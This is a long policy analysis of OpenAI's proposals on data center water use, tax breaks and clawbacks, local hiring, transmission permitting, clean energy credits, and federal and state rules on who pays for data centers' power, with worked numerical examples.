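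Some places have no water permit to enforce. Texas landowners can generally pump the groundwater under their land, and parts of the state have no local groundwater district to restrict them. Ruddarraju (2026), who leads computing technology at OpenAI, wrote to Governor Abbott that AI infrastructure should "use water responsibly". A reporting law in Texas would show how much water a campus pumped, but it would not define how much use is responsible.

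The Dalles shows why the timing of disclosure matters. In November 2021, the city council approved an agreement to expand the water system for Google. The public saw the company's water use only about a year later, after the court fight ended, so the figures could inform the next negotiation but not that one.

Penalties for failing to report have a similar limit. The AI Now Institute's *Require Comprehensive Reporting* recommends that federal agencies be able to suspend or revoke the permits of data centers that fail to disclose their expected water use and other figures. That would give companies a strong reason to report honestly, but it would not stop a campus that reports all its water use from draining the aquifer.

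Limits on a campus's water use can come from a state permit or from a city's supply contract with the campus. The earlier version of Florida's bill included rules for these permits. It required a hearing before officials could approve certain applications and gave special treatment to changes that a large data center proposed to its permit. A city can write limits into its supply contract, including a daily maximum and a lower one during droughts. It would need daily meter readings to enforce them, since a monthly average could hide a week in August when the campus exceeded the maximum.

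## Tax breaks, local jobs and local suppliers

Governments can also set conditions in tax agreements, because developers usually want the tax break. OpenAI recommends that governments disclose the terms of the tax breaks they give to data centers. It wants each agreement to include measurable obligations and a clawback, a clause that makes the company repay the tax break if it doesn't meet them.

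Neither recommendation would reduce the number or size of tax breaks. In its October 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI itself asked that a tax credit for chip factories also cover AI data centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025).

### How the tax breaks work

States often exempt data centers from sales tax on their equipment. Cities and counties often grant a property tax abatement, which lowers the tax on land, buildings or equipment for a fixed number of years.

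Virginia has had a sales tax exemption for data centers since 2010. To qualify, an operator generally has to create at least 50 jobs and invest $150 million, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). The exemption covers servers, the software that runs them, chillers and backup generators. It also covers replacements and upgrades bought later.

Exempting servers from sales tax is expensive because data centers replace them regularly. Suppose a data center buys $1 billion of servers in a state with a 6 percent sales tax. The exemption saves it $60 million. If it replaces the servers every five years at the same price, it buys four sets in 20 years and saves $240 million. A factory that spends $1 billion on machines that last 20 years would save only $60 million under the same exemption.

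The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives totals for the operators that use the exemption. The operators supplied the figures, and the state did not check them.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | $32.0 billion | $48.6 billion |
| Equipment and software exempt from sales tax | $21.7 billion | $33.2 billion |
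| Sales tax waived | $1.29 billion | $1.94 billion |
| Total jobs | 7,955 | 9,395 |
| New jobs in that year | 1,197 | 1,610 |

The amount of tax waived rose by 50 percent in a year, while jobs rose by 18 percent. New construction accounts for much of the increase in waived tax. According to Virginia Business, Kimberly Sarte of the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the Virginia legislature's auditor, expects the cost to keep rising as data centers grow and "continue replenishing equipment that is exempted".

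Other states have also underestimated the cost. Texas, for example, raised its projected revenue loss for fiscal 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion within 23 months. Taxpayers cannot track such changes in 12 of the 32 states with tax breaks for data centers, because those states have not disclosed even the total revenue they lose.

Equipment also matters most for property tax. A Georgia state review looked at four new data centers in metro Atlanta. The land was worth $26 million per complex on average, and servers and electrical equipment added $1.8 billion, according to Capitol Beat. If a county taxed both at 1 percent of their value, the land would bring in $260,000 a year and the equipment $18 million. A county that abated only the equipment tax would give up nearly all of that money.

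Computers lose value quickly, so a county's tax revenue from them falls each year until the operator installs new ones. Upgrades therefore raise revenue for a county that taxes equipment, but a state that exempts the equipment from sales tax forgoes more revenue with each upgrade. An abatement agreement should specify whether replacement servers get a new abatement period. If they do, the county might never collect the full tax.

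### What a clawback recovers

Suppose a county gives a developer a $100 million tax break in return for 200 permanent jobs, and the developer creates only 120. Under a proportional clawback, it repays $40 million because it fell 40 percent short. If the contract only requires "best efforts" to hire 200 people, the developer repays nothing as long as it made a serious attempt.

Some clawbacks require full repayment below a job threshold and none at or above it. Suppose a developer receives a $100 million tax break for promising 200 jobs, and the threshold is 160. It repays the full $100 million if it hires 120 people and nothing if it hires 160, although a proportional clause would recover $20 million at 160 jobs.

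The agreement also has to define what counts as a job. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) cites data center representatives who said a typical 250,000-square-foot building may have about 50 full-time workers, about half of them contractors. If half of the 120 workers in the example are contractors and the agreement counts only the developer's own employees, the developer is 140 jobs short and owes $70 million. The date of the count matters too, because a company that has to show 200 jobs only once could cut them the following year.

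As with electricity contracts, the county would want a guarantee from the developer's parent company. Or it could check the payroll each year before granting that year's tax break, so it would have no money to recover.

A measurable obligation can still be easy to meet. Virginia's 50-job minimum is simple to check, but the 62 operators that filed reports for fiscal 2025 averaged about 152 jobs each. A clawback tied to the minimum would have recovered nothing from an average operator, even though the state waived about $207,000 in sales tax that year for every job at those operators, new or existing.

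Because data centers employ so few people for their cost, a state may get more by tying tax breaks to conditions other than jobs. JLARC suggested that Virginia could make its exemption depend on cleaner backup generators, a noise study before construction near homes, or certification to an energy management standard. Officials can verify each condition, and an operator that wants a tax break worth hundreds of millions of dollars has a strong reason to comply.

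### What disclosure would add

Virginia publishes more than many states, but its law prohibits the tax department from releasing figures that could identify a company. Residents can see what the whole program costs, but not how much each operator received. The legislature would have to change that law before the state could publish what each company saves as well as the terms it agreed to.

Separate disclosures by the state and the county could also hide the full cost. Suppose each gives a developer $100 million for the same 200 jobs. Each agreement costs $500,000 a job, but together they cost the public $1 million a job. For this reason, Bloomberg Government's commentary on OpenAI's request for the federal credit, *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that companies receiving federal tax incentives should have to disclose overlapping state and local deals.

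A state that adopted OpenAI's proposals could also require evaluations of its tax breaks and end those that fail, because legislators can't judge from the disclosed terms alone whether a tax break worked. Minnesota law, for example, requires evaluations of tax incentives that cover nine topics, including the incentive's purpose and the revenue the state gives up each year, according to the Minnesota Legislative Budget Office's *UGA Data Center Evaluation Report*.

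### Whether the data centers would have come anyway

The value of a tax break to a state depends mostly on how many data centers would have come without it. If a company would have built there anyway, the state gives up tax revenue without gaining a data center.

Virginia waived $3.2 billion in sales tax in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Its economic development agency expected the same companies to generate $5.3 billion in state and local tax revenue over five years, $2.1 billion more than the waived tax. The agency then assumed that 90 percent of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, a figure from a 2019 JLARC review. On that assumption, the exemption left Virginia and its local governments about $1.3 billion better off than without it.

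The result is very different if every data center would have come without the exemption. Governments would then have collected both the $5.3 billion and the $3.2 billion, or about $8.6 billion, by not offering it. They would have needed only a quarter of the investment to end up with the same $2.1 billion.

Georgia's estimate was very different from Virginia's. Its review concluded that 70 percent of data center construction in the state would have happened without the tax break, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. If that were also true in Virginia, the exemption would have left governments there about $3.9 billion worse off. The review still found a net gain for Georgia's economy, but without the tax break the state could have had most of that gain and collected most of the tax.

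Neither percentage is easy to verify, since nobody can observe where a company would have built under different rules. Operators told JLARC that the exemption was an important factor in their decisions, but they benefit from saying so. Their answer is still plausible, because most of the states competing with Virginia offer similar exemptions. A state that ended its exemption alone could lose projects to its neighbors, though each would probably lose much less if they all ended theirs together. OpenAI's disclosure rules and clawbacks would leave that competition in place.

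The Virginia estimate has other weaknesses. The agency counted existing jobs as saved by the exemption, and it added together two overlapping five-year periods, so it appears to have counted some workers' taxes twice. It also left out local tax breaks. But it may have understated parts of the benefit, because it omitted some smaller taxes and because data center buildings last much longer than five years.

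Local governments account for $3.6 billion of the expected $5.3 billion in revenue, mainly from property tax, while the state would have received most of the waived sales tax. JLARC estimated that the state gets back 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it waives, according to *Primary documents*, a collection of notes on the audit. A program can therefore lose money for the state and still raise a lot of revenue for a county. In 2024, Loudoun County collected $733 million in property tax from data centers, about a third of its property tax revenue. JLARC found that the industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue across five Virginia localities with established data center markets.

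Central Washington also has some evidence of local gains. According to a report from the Washington State Department of Revenue (2025), data centers drove down the property tax rate there from $9.82 per $1,000 of value in 2023 to $7.82 in 2025. The owner of a home worth $300,000 in both years would pay $600 less in 2025 than in 2023. But rising home values also lower the rate, because Washington limits how fast most property tax collections can grow, and an owner whose home gained value would save less.

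Supporters of Virginia's exemption point to workers' pay. Cardinal News (2026) reports that a state study ranked the exemption as Virginia's second-best incentive, with about $6 of labor income for every dollar waived. This is compatible with the 48 cents, because the state taxes only a small part of that income. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, cites JLARC's finding that data centers made up 84 percent of the capital investment that the economic development agency tracked from fiscal 2022 to 2024. That finding does not show how much of the investment the exemption caused.

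### Virginia's fight over its exemption

In 2026, the Virginia Senate tried to end the exemption in 2027, eight years before it expires. The House of Delegates and Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed this, partly to preserve the state's existing agreements with operators. The disagreement held up the state budget until late June, about a week before a possible partial government shutdown. Lawmakers then kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centers use. The Senate approved the budget by 23 votes to 16 and the House by 71 to 22, WTOP (2026) reported.

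Virginia's new tax should raise $1.2 billion over two years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). That is $600 million a year, enough to replace about 31 percent of the sales tax that the state waived in fiscal 2025.

An AI campus would probably repay a smaller share. A 100-megawatt campus running around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so it would owe about $9.6 million a year in the new tax. If a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $40 billion and lasts five years, as in the earlier example about idle chips, the campus would buy $4 billion of equipment every five years. The exemption would save it $240 million each time, or $48 million a year, which is five times what it would owe in the new tax. A data center with cheaper servers would save less sales tax but owe the same tax on its electricity.

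Spanberger said the compromise would make the industry pay "its fair share" (Bloomberg Government, *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers*, 2026). State senators disagreed and vowed to keep fighting for repeal (Andrews, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk*, 2026).

In 2024, JLARC gave the legislature the option of letting Virginia's full exemption end in 2035 and replacing it with a partial one until 2050. Most of the economic benefit comes while companies are building, so a smaller tax break in later years would match the smaller benefit to the state. JLARC also noted that companies usually compare sites by their costs over 15 to 20 years. A state that wants to influence where they build therefore has to commit itself long in advance, which makes a badly written agreement hard to correct.

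### Construction, permanent and indirect jobs

Developers' job totals often combine permanent workers with construction workers, who leave when the buildings are finished. The totals may also include indirect jobs at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where all these workers spend their wages.

JLARC's breakdown, reproduced in *Primary documents*, shows that few of the 74,000 jobs that data centers support in Virginia are permanent jobs at data centers. The 74,000 total is the most quoted figure for the state.

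| | Direct jobs | Other jobs supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 35,000 | 24,000 | 59,000 |
| Operations | 4,400 | 10,600 | 15,000 |
| Total | 39,400 | 34,600 | 74,000 |

Direct operations jobs make up about 6 percent of the total. Georgia's review shows a similar pattern, with 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 operations jobs in 2025.

Construction jobs are still valuable to the people who get them. Building a single data center takes 12 to 18 months and employs about 1,500 people at its peak, according to JLARC. If the average workforce over 18 months is half the peak, construction provides 1,125 person-years of work. The building's 50 permanent workers would take more than 22 years to match that. Northern Virginia can keep construction workers employed because companies there keep starting new buildings. A town with one campus may lose most of those jobs within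 a few years.

For the Saline, Michigan, campus, OpenAI forecasts more than 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 permanent jobs on site, 1,500 jobs county-wide and another 1,000 indirect jobs. A clawback could easily cover the 450 on-site jobs because officials can check them against a payroll, which they cannot do for indirect jobs.

Economists estimate indirect jobs with a multiplier, the number of other jobs that each direct job supports. They usually take it from a model of what each industry buys from the others. In Washington State, a government working group on data centers heard estimates of about four and about six indirect jobs for each direct one. Data centers in the town of Quincy have created about 900 direct jobs, so these multipliers imply about 3,600 or 5,400 indirect jobs there. Virginia's economic development agency used a model that implies a multiplier of about 2.4, which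 would give Quincy about 2,100.

OpenAI's Michigan forecast is at the high end of this range. If all 2,500 county-wide and indirect jobs depend on the 450 permanent ones, the multiplier is about 5.6. Some of the 2,500 may instead depend on construction, and those will not last.

The best way to test a job forecast is to check it against a campus that has already opened. OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, was training and running AI models by January 2026. The community plan OpenAI published that month promised an academy there to train local workers but gave no forecast or count of jobs at the site. Quincy's figure of 900 jobs is an actual count, but it covers several data centers, so it can't be used to check whether any one company kept its promise.

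Public hiring reports, which OpenAI also supports, could provide that comparison. To be useful, they would have to separate construction jobs from permanent ones and employees from contractors. They would also have to record where workers lived before they were hired, because a crew from another state brings local motels a year of business but does little to reduce local unemployment. OpenAI plans to report every year on local hiring for its campus in Pike County, Ohio.

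### Training and purchasing plans

OpenAI wants companies to plan training with unions and community colleges, based on forecasts of the workers they will need. The main difficulty is that an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so a resident who starts one on the day construction begins would still be an apprentice when a typical data center building opens. Apprentices work and earn wages while they learn, but the developer would have to bring in most of its fully trained electricians from elsewhere.

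Large campuses give residents a better chance to train in time for the jobs because developers build them in phases. At OpenAI's Effingham County campus, for example, someone who began an apprenticeship in 2027 could qualify in time for the last phase in 2032. Courses for data center technicians are shorter, and a college could start one about a year before a building opens.

A forecast can also be wrong. If a college hires instructors and buys equipment to train 200 technicians, and the developer then cancels half the campus, the college is left with costs it can't recover, like a utility that built a substation for the project. OpenAI's proposals use financial guarantees to protect electricity customers from the utility's unrecovered costs. A state could ask developers to guarantee the cost of training places too.

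Unions can reduce the risk for workers because they place members on many projects. OpenAI says the PORTS-Pike Campus project in Pike County has a memorandum of understanding with North America's Building Trades Unions. The company also plans to work with the state's building trades council, local colleges and apprenticeship programs to prepare residents for construction, technical and operating jobs. An electrician who trains for the campus could later work on a hospital or factory, and would have more choices than someone who took a narrow course in one company's servers.

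OpenAI proposes that companies share their purchasing plans early enough for local firms to bid. A small firm may need months to hire workers and obtain a bond, a guarantee that an insurer will pay if the firm fails to finish the job. But early notice of a single $60 million contract does not help a local electrical firm that can only get a bond for up to $5 million. That firm could compete if the developer divided the work into 12 contracts, or required the main contractor to hire local firms for part of it.

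Even then, local firms can compete for only part of what developers spend. In fiscal 2025, Virginia's data center operators spent about $12.9 billion on site work and buildings, which was 27 percent of their total investment, while tax-exempt equipment and software made up 68 percent. JLARC found that most construction spending probably stays in Virginia, since much of it goes to in-state businesses for materials and services. Few host towns have a company that makes servers, and a year's notice of a developer's plans is not enough time to start one.

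### Whether hardware upgrades sustain local work

According to Sataua, the blueprint claims that hardware upgrades sustain demand for skilled workers and local suppliers. Virginia's records support part of this claim. The state's economic development agency found that a five-year replacement cycle is still the industry's rule of thumb. It assumes that existing jobs depend partly on replacing equipment, because a data center with obsolete equipment could close. Operators reported 7,785 existing jobs in fiscal 2025, close to the total of 7,955 they reported a year earlier, so the jobs seem to last.

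New AI chips often use more power in the same space, so an upgrade may also require electricians to install heavier cables and pipefitters to change the cooling system. Local firms could do much of this work, which would recur every few years.

However, the upgrades probably require little work compared with the cost of the equipment. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus has 100,000 servers and replaces a fifth of them each year. If removing an old server and installing and testing a new one takes ten hours of labor, the upgrades would need 200,000 hours a year, or about 100 full-time workers. At 50 hours per server, they would need about 500. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the new equipment would cost $8 billion a year, and a 6 percent sales tax exemption would be worth $480 million. The state would therefore waive about $1 million to $5 million a year for each upgrade job.

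JLARC's audit also found that most of the industry's economic benefits come from construction rather than continuing operations, even though Virginia has had large data centers long enough to see several rounds of equipment replacement. Replacements may become less frequent, because more companies are keeping their equipment for longer than five years.

OpenAI's claim is therefore more convincing about a modest number of steady technical jobs than about business for local suppliers. A state could test it by requiring hiring reports to list separately the hours worked on upgrades and the share of upgrade spending that went to firms in the county.

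## What the blueprint asks of Congress, and pending federal policy

The blueprint asks Congress to speed up transmission upgrades and to restore and expand federal tax incentives for clean electricity. Within a month, Congress met much of the first request by passing a permitting law, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026. Granting the second would reverse part of the budget law that Trump signed in July 2025.

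Both would increase the supply of electricity and could hold down wholesale prices, which state tariffs barely affect.

### Why a transmission line takes so long

According to FedScoop, OpenAI's 2024 infrastructure paper named "planning, permitting, and payment" as perhaps the greatest obstacle to expanding the energy supply for AI. A transmission line can stall over federal permits, the consent of the states it crosses, or who pays for it.

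If a transmission line crosses federal land, a federal agency must approve it, and the National Environmental Policy Act requires the agency to study the environmental effects first. The developer may also need permits for wetlands, endangered species and historic sites. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit on the longest environmental studies, but opponents can still sue once a study is finished. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico used SunZia, a 550-mile line, as an example when he introduced the new permitting bill, according to Heatmap News' *Why Everyone Loves BAAJA’s Transmission Section* (2026). Developers began planning SunZia in 2006 to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, and started building it in 2023.

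Each state along the route normally has to approve the line too, and a state commission mostly considers what its own residents would gain. In 2007 Arizona's commission refused a line to southern California, largely because Californians would have received most of the benefit. In 2005 Congress gave FERC the power to approve lines when a state fails to act, but only in corridors that the Department of Energy designates. In 2021 it extended that power to lines a state has refused. FERC approved no lines this way in the first 20 years.

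The third obstacle is deciding who pays. FERC generally holds that customers should pay roughly in proportion to their benefit. Suppose a $2 billion line would bring $500 million in benefits to State A, where the wind farms are, $300 million to State B, which it crosses, and $2.2 billion to State C, where the data centers are. Under FERC's principle, State A would pay $333 million, State B $200 million and State C $1.47 billion. But nobody can observe these benefits in advance, so each state has a reason to argue that its own are small.

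Two North Dakota Republicans, Senator Kevin Cramer and Representative Julie Fedorchak, are sponsoring the FAIR Act. It would bar regulators from charging a line's costs to customers in a state whose officials did not expressly consent to it, according to a bill tracker from ACEG (2026), a coalition that campaigns for more transmission. If State B withheld its consent in the example, A would pay about $370 million and C $1.63 billion, while B would still get its $300 million of benefits. A and C could then withhold their consent too, and there might never be enough paying customers to fund the line.

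### The permitting law of December 2026

The new law is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA. Heinrich and three other senators, two Republicans and a Democrat, unveiled it on September 30. According to *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (Treisman, 2026), the Senate passed it on November 19 with little debate. The House passed it in early December. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* calls it the biggest overhaul in decades of government permitting for energy and infrastructure projects.

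The bill's transmission section had unusually wide support. Heatmap News found that the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club and five clean energy trade groups favored it, though the two environmental groups objected to other parts of the bill. The investor Tom Steyer wrote that the section's expanded authority to site power lines would bring affordable energy to more people.

The rest of the law divided them. *Lame Duck Permitting ‘Reform’ Bill a Bad Deal* (2026), from the Center for Progressive Reform, acknowledged "real transmission and grid reforms" but objected that the bill paired them with a broad rewrite of four laws, which cover environmental reviews, clean water, endangered species and historic preservation. Tribal groups also opposed the bill, while unions and the clean energy industry supported it. The law should also speed up fossil fuel projects, so data centers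 could get more gas power as well as more wind and solar.

OpenAI therefore has much of what it asked for on permits, but the blueprint's request to Congress includes no formula for deciding who pays. S&P Global reported that witnesses at a House hearing in May disagreed about a stronger federal role in siting but generally supported new federal guidelines on planning transmission lines between regions and sharing their cost. Bloomberg Law's *Electric Grid Expansion in Permitting Push Splits US Lawmakers* (2026) reported that House members were also divided over transmission that month.

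Upgrading existing lines avoids some of these disputes because it needs little or no new land. A utility can often replace the wires on existing towers with newer ones that carry up to twice as much power. The REWIRE Act, from Senators Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Republican, would ease environmental permitting for such projects (Picon, 2026, *Bipartisan permitting plan seeks to expand grid capacity*). *The Build More Agenda*, from the bipartisan Build America Caucus in the House, sets a goal of doubling what existing lines can carry. Upgrades are also the work most likely to finish in time for the campuses that OpenAI has already announced, because a new long-distance line would still take years to build after it received its permits.

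Opposition to data centers could slow new transmission lines regardless of federal law. In *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation*, Haq (2026), who heads the clean energy advocacy group CleanEcon, warns that a growing number of communities are fighting solar, wind and transmission projects because they suspect the power will go to data centers at residents' expense. A state or federal rule that made data centers pay their share might weaken that objection. If so, OpenAI's requests to the states would help with its request to Congress.

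### What happened to the clean electricity tax credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave developers of new clean power plants a choice of two main tax credits. One pays about 3 cents for each kilowatt-hour a plant generates in its first ten years, if the developer meets wage and apprenticeship rules. The other covers 30 percent of the cost of building the plant, on similar conditions.

A 200-megawatt wind farm that averages 40 percent of its capacity generates about 701,000 megawatt-hours a year. At $30 per megawatt-hour, the first credit is worth $21 million a year, or $210 million over ten years. Without it, the owner would have to charge customers about $38 more per megawatt-hour to earn the same amount after a 21 percent corporate tax.

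The 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, ended these credits early for wind and solar. Projects that start construction after July 4, 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. Those that started by the July deadline generally have about four years to finish, so developers can keep opening subsidized wind and solar farms until around the end of 2030. The law also ended the tax credit for homeowners' purchases of rooftop solar panels at the end of 2025.

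Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects can still get full tax credits if they start construction by the end of 2033, and smaller credits if they start in the two years after that. But since January 2026, new projects have had to limit the materials and parts they buy from companies with ties to China and a few other countries to qualify. This is a particular problem for battery projects because China makes most batteries.

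These dates affect OpenAI's own campus in Effingham County, Georgia, which will receive power in phases from 2028 to 2032. A developer who starts building a solar farm in 2027 to supply one of those phases would have to finish it that year to get the credit. A new nuclear plant would qualify but would be very unlikely to be ready by 2032.

In *Glass Half Full*, a commentary from a research center at MIT, Bermel (2026) modeled the US power sector under the 2025 law and compared it with a scenario that kept the 2022 law and the Biden administration's environmental regulations. From 2025 to 2035, the country would still add 74 percent as much clean capacity and 71 percent as much clean generation as in that scenario, and achieve 67 percent of the emissions cuts.

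Bermel removed both the regulations and the tax credits, so restoring the credits alone might recover less than the missing quarter of new capacity. Fossil fuel capacity barely differed between the two scenarios, which suggests that existing plants would make up some of the shortfall by running more, burning fuel that customers have to pay for. Bermel expects the cuts to contribute to higher energy prices, project cancellations and job losses, and to leave the grid with less new power while demand is surging.

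Data center developers can turn to gas instead of waiting for clean power. By October 2026, they had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants to avoid the slow process of connecting to the grid, according to data from the research firm Cleanview cited by Haq. That equals about 9 percent of the capacity of all US power plants. In 2025, more than 1,700 gigawatts of solar, wind and storage projects were waiting to connect. That figure greatly overstates the available supply, because developers withdraw most projects in these queues and solar and wind farms rarely run at full output. Even so, a tax credit will not produce much power if the projects cannot connect, which is a reason to pursue OpenAI's two requests together.

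The credits also complicate OpenAI's promise to pay its own way. A one-gigawatt campus running around the clock uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. If all of that came from new wind and solar farms with a credit of $30 per megawatt-hour, federal taxpayers would contribute about $263 million a year, even if OpenAI paid its suppliers in full and left other electricity customers with none of the cost. Defenders of the credits would answer that every customer gains from more supply, especially from plants with no fuel costs.

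*The Cheap Energy Act* (2025), a draft from House Democrats' Sustainable Energy and Environment Coalition (SEEC), would do most of what OpenAI wants by repealing the 2025 rollbacks and restoring the 2022 tax credits. OpenAI's call to "expand" the credits goes further. One possible expansion is a 30 percent tax credit for large transmission projects, which Heinrich proposed in an earlier Congress.

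### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The Trump administration has so far relied more on company promises than on laws to keep data center costs off household bills. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to build, buy or fund enough new generating capacity to meet their data centers' demand, and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them (POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*). They also agreed to work with grid operators on backup power (Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way*).

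No regulator enforces the ratepayer protection pledge. In *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, the law firm Perkins Coie describes the approach as the industry making its own commitments instead of the government imposing new legal mandates.

In July the White House extended the pledge to utilities, states and other developers. Twenty-three governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers had joined by then, MeriTalk reported. The White House said the pledge now covered 80 percent of the power delivered to US homes and businesses and protected 263 million people from rate increases. Those figures measure how many customers the participating sellers serve, not whether anyone's bill is lower.

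The pledge goes further than the blueprint on power supply. As Deutscher and EconoTimes describe it, the blueprint would make developers pay the additional costs they create but would not require them to add new power plants, which could hold down capacity prices. The blueprint goes further on almost everything else, because it asks for binding rules that would require every developer to provide financial guarantees in case a project fails and to report its electricity use publicly.

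### FERC's proceeding on connecting large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) could set binding terms for connecting data centers to the interstate grid, which the pledge cannot do. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider taking jurisdiction over connections of more than 20 megawatts to interstate transmission lines. Among other terms, his proposal would make these large customers pay for all the grid upgrades they require, and those willing to cut their demand would have their requests handled faster.

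FERC responded on June 18, 2026, with show cause orders to the regional grid operators it regulates. It found that their rules for connecting large loads appeared inadequate, and told them to justify the rules or propose better ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* says FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash" (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

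The orders cover who pays as well as how quickly customers connect. FERC's public participation office describes the parts on cost transparency and customer protection in *Cost Transparency and Customer Protection Initiatives*. There is no single national formula yet because each operator proposes its own. Once FERC approves an operator's rules, they are binding, and FERC can fine a company that breaks them.

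In its latest order, issued in October 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads. The plan would have let PJM cut power to any that had not brought matching new generation. FERC said this provision intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

PJM and the other operators filed new proposals in November. PJM now wants to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint review can save money because a 500-megawatt campus and a 500-megawatt plant that connect near each other may need fewer new lines than either would alone. Other operators focused on flexible demand, terms for customers who bring their own capacity, and showing costs more clearly.

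Much of this agrees with the blueprint. Savalia, an electrical engineer, argues in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives* (2026) that the customers who get power sooner under the June orders will be those ready to adjust their demand. OpenAI also wants utilities to offer customers earlier power in exchange for this flexibility.

### State commissions or FERC

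The blueprint depends on state commissions to make data centers pay, but federal rules on large connections could take part of that decision away from them. A large campus may connect directly to a high-voltage interstate transmission line, which FERC regulates, while buying its electricity at retail, which the states regulate.

Wright argues that connecting to an interstate line is part of transmission. FERC has set standard terms for connecting large power plants since 2003, and he sees large customers as no different. Developers have practical reasons to agree. A company that builds in ten states could follow one set of procedures and deadlines, and a slow utility would have to answer to a federal regulator. OpenAI warned FERC about waits of many years.

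State regulators reply that serving retail customers is their job, and that connecting a customer is the first step. They also have to make sure the utility has enough power plants for everyone. If a federal rule gave a campus the right to connect by a certain date, the state could be left to find the supply and explain the cost to voters. The AI Now Institute objects more broadly to a federal drive to preempt state and local authority for the benefit of AI data centers, and urges Congress to resist it.

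FERC's October order gave the states some support on cutting demand. In 2016, the Supreme Court let FERC regulate payments to retail customers who reduce their demand in wholesale markets, partly because taking part was voluntary. FERC can therefore let a grid operator pay a campus to cut its use, but its authority is less certain if the operator forces a retail customer to do so. For now, OpenAI's proposal for flexible connections depends mainly on utilities and state commissions.

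States may need FERC's help to make a campus pay for the grid upgrades it requires. For example, a campus might require a $200 million upgrade to the regional grid, with federal rules spreading the cost across the region according to peak demand. If the campus's state had a fifth of that demand, the state's customers would owe $40 million, and its commission could assign all of it to the campus. Customers in neighboring states would owe the other $160 million. Their commissions have no power over the campus, so only FERC could make it pay the full $200 million.

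A federal rule of that kind would advance the blueprint's goal in a different way. It would also leave most of a state's large-load tariff unchanged, since contract length, exit fees and minimum charges for power plants are terms of retail service. But a weak rule could work against that goal. If FERC let developers spread the cost of upgrades widely, state commissions would have to pass those charges on.

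Developers do not always prefer to deal with the federal government, because state-by-state deals let a large company bargain while utilities compete for its business. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), Drew Marsh, the head of the utility company Entergy, described recruiting the industry with "attractive power agreements" that also benefit existing customers. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was disappointed that companies that had signed the pledge were also opposing state efforts to make them keep it. If the critic is right, OpenAI's public support for binding state rules sets it apart from some other signers, at least in its stated position.

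Any broad claim of federal authority over large customers would probably end up in court. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law, so FERC's view of its powers would count for less. A campus could be running before the courts decided who had the right to set its terms.

### The main bills on data centers' power costs

Congress could settle parts of this dispute itself. Patel (2026) reported in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* that in July, as the White House was expanding the pledge, lawmakers were working to turn protections like those in the pledge into law. The bills' requirements differ widely.

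| Measure | What data centers would pay for | Who would enforce it | Compared with the blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | New power supply and grid upgrades | Nobody | Further on supply; not binding |
| FERC's June 2026 orders | Depends on each grid operator's new rules | FERC | Agrees on flexible connections |
| Ratepayer Protection Act (Evans and Castor) | The full additional cost of grid upgrades | State commissions | Closest match on costs |
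| Power for the People Act (Van Hollen) | Costs assigned to a separate class for data centers | Regulators that set the rates | Similar on costs; adds separate queues for data centers |
| Protecting Ratepayers Act (Donalds) | Their own power and water | Federal government | Much stricter |
| GRID Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Their own power, off the grid | Federal government | Conflicts with easier grid connections |

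The bill from Representatives Gabe Evans, a Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Democrat, has advanced furthest, and it passed out of committee unanimously, according to Columbia Gorge News. It would create a federal standard for recovering the "full, incremental costs" of upgrades that serve large customers. OpenAI uses similar wording.

A federal standard may still leave the decision with the states. The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which requires state utility commissions to formally consider each federal standard but lets them decline to adopt it. If the new standard worked the same way, a state with a strong tariff would change nothing, and a state that wanted to attract data centers with low prices could hold a hearing and reject the standard. The blueprint, by contrast, asks for state rules that would bind developers.

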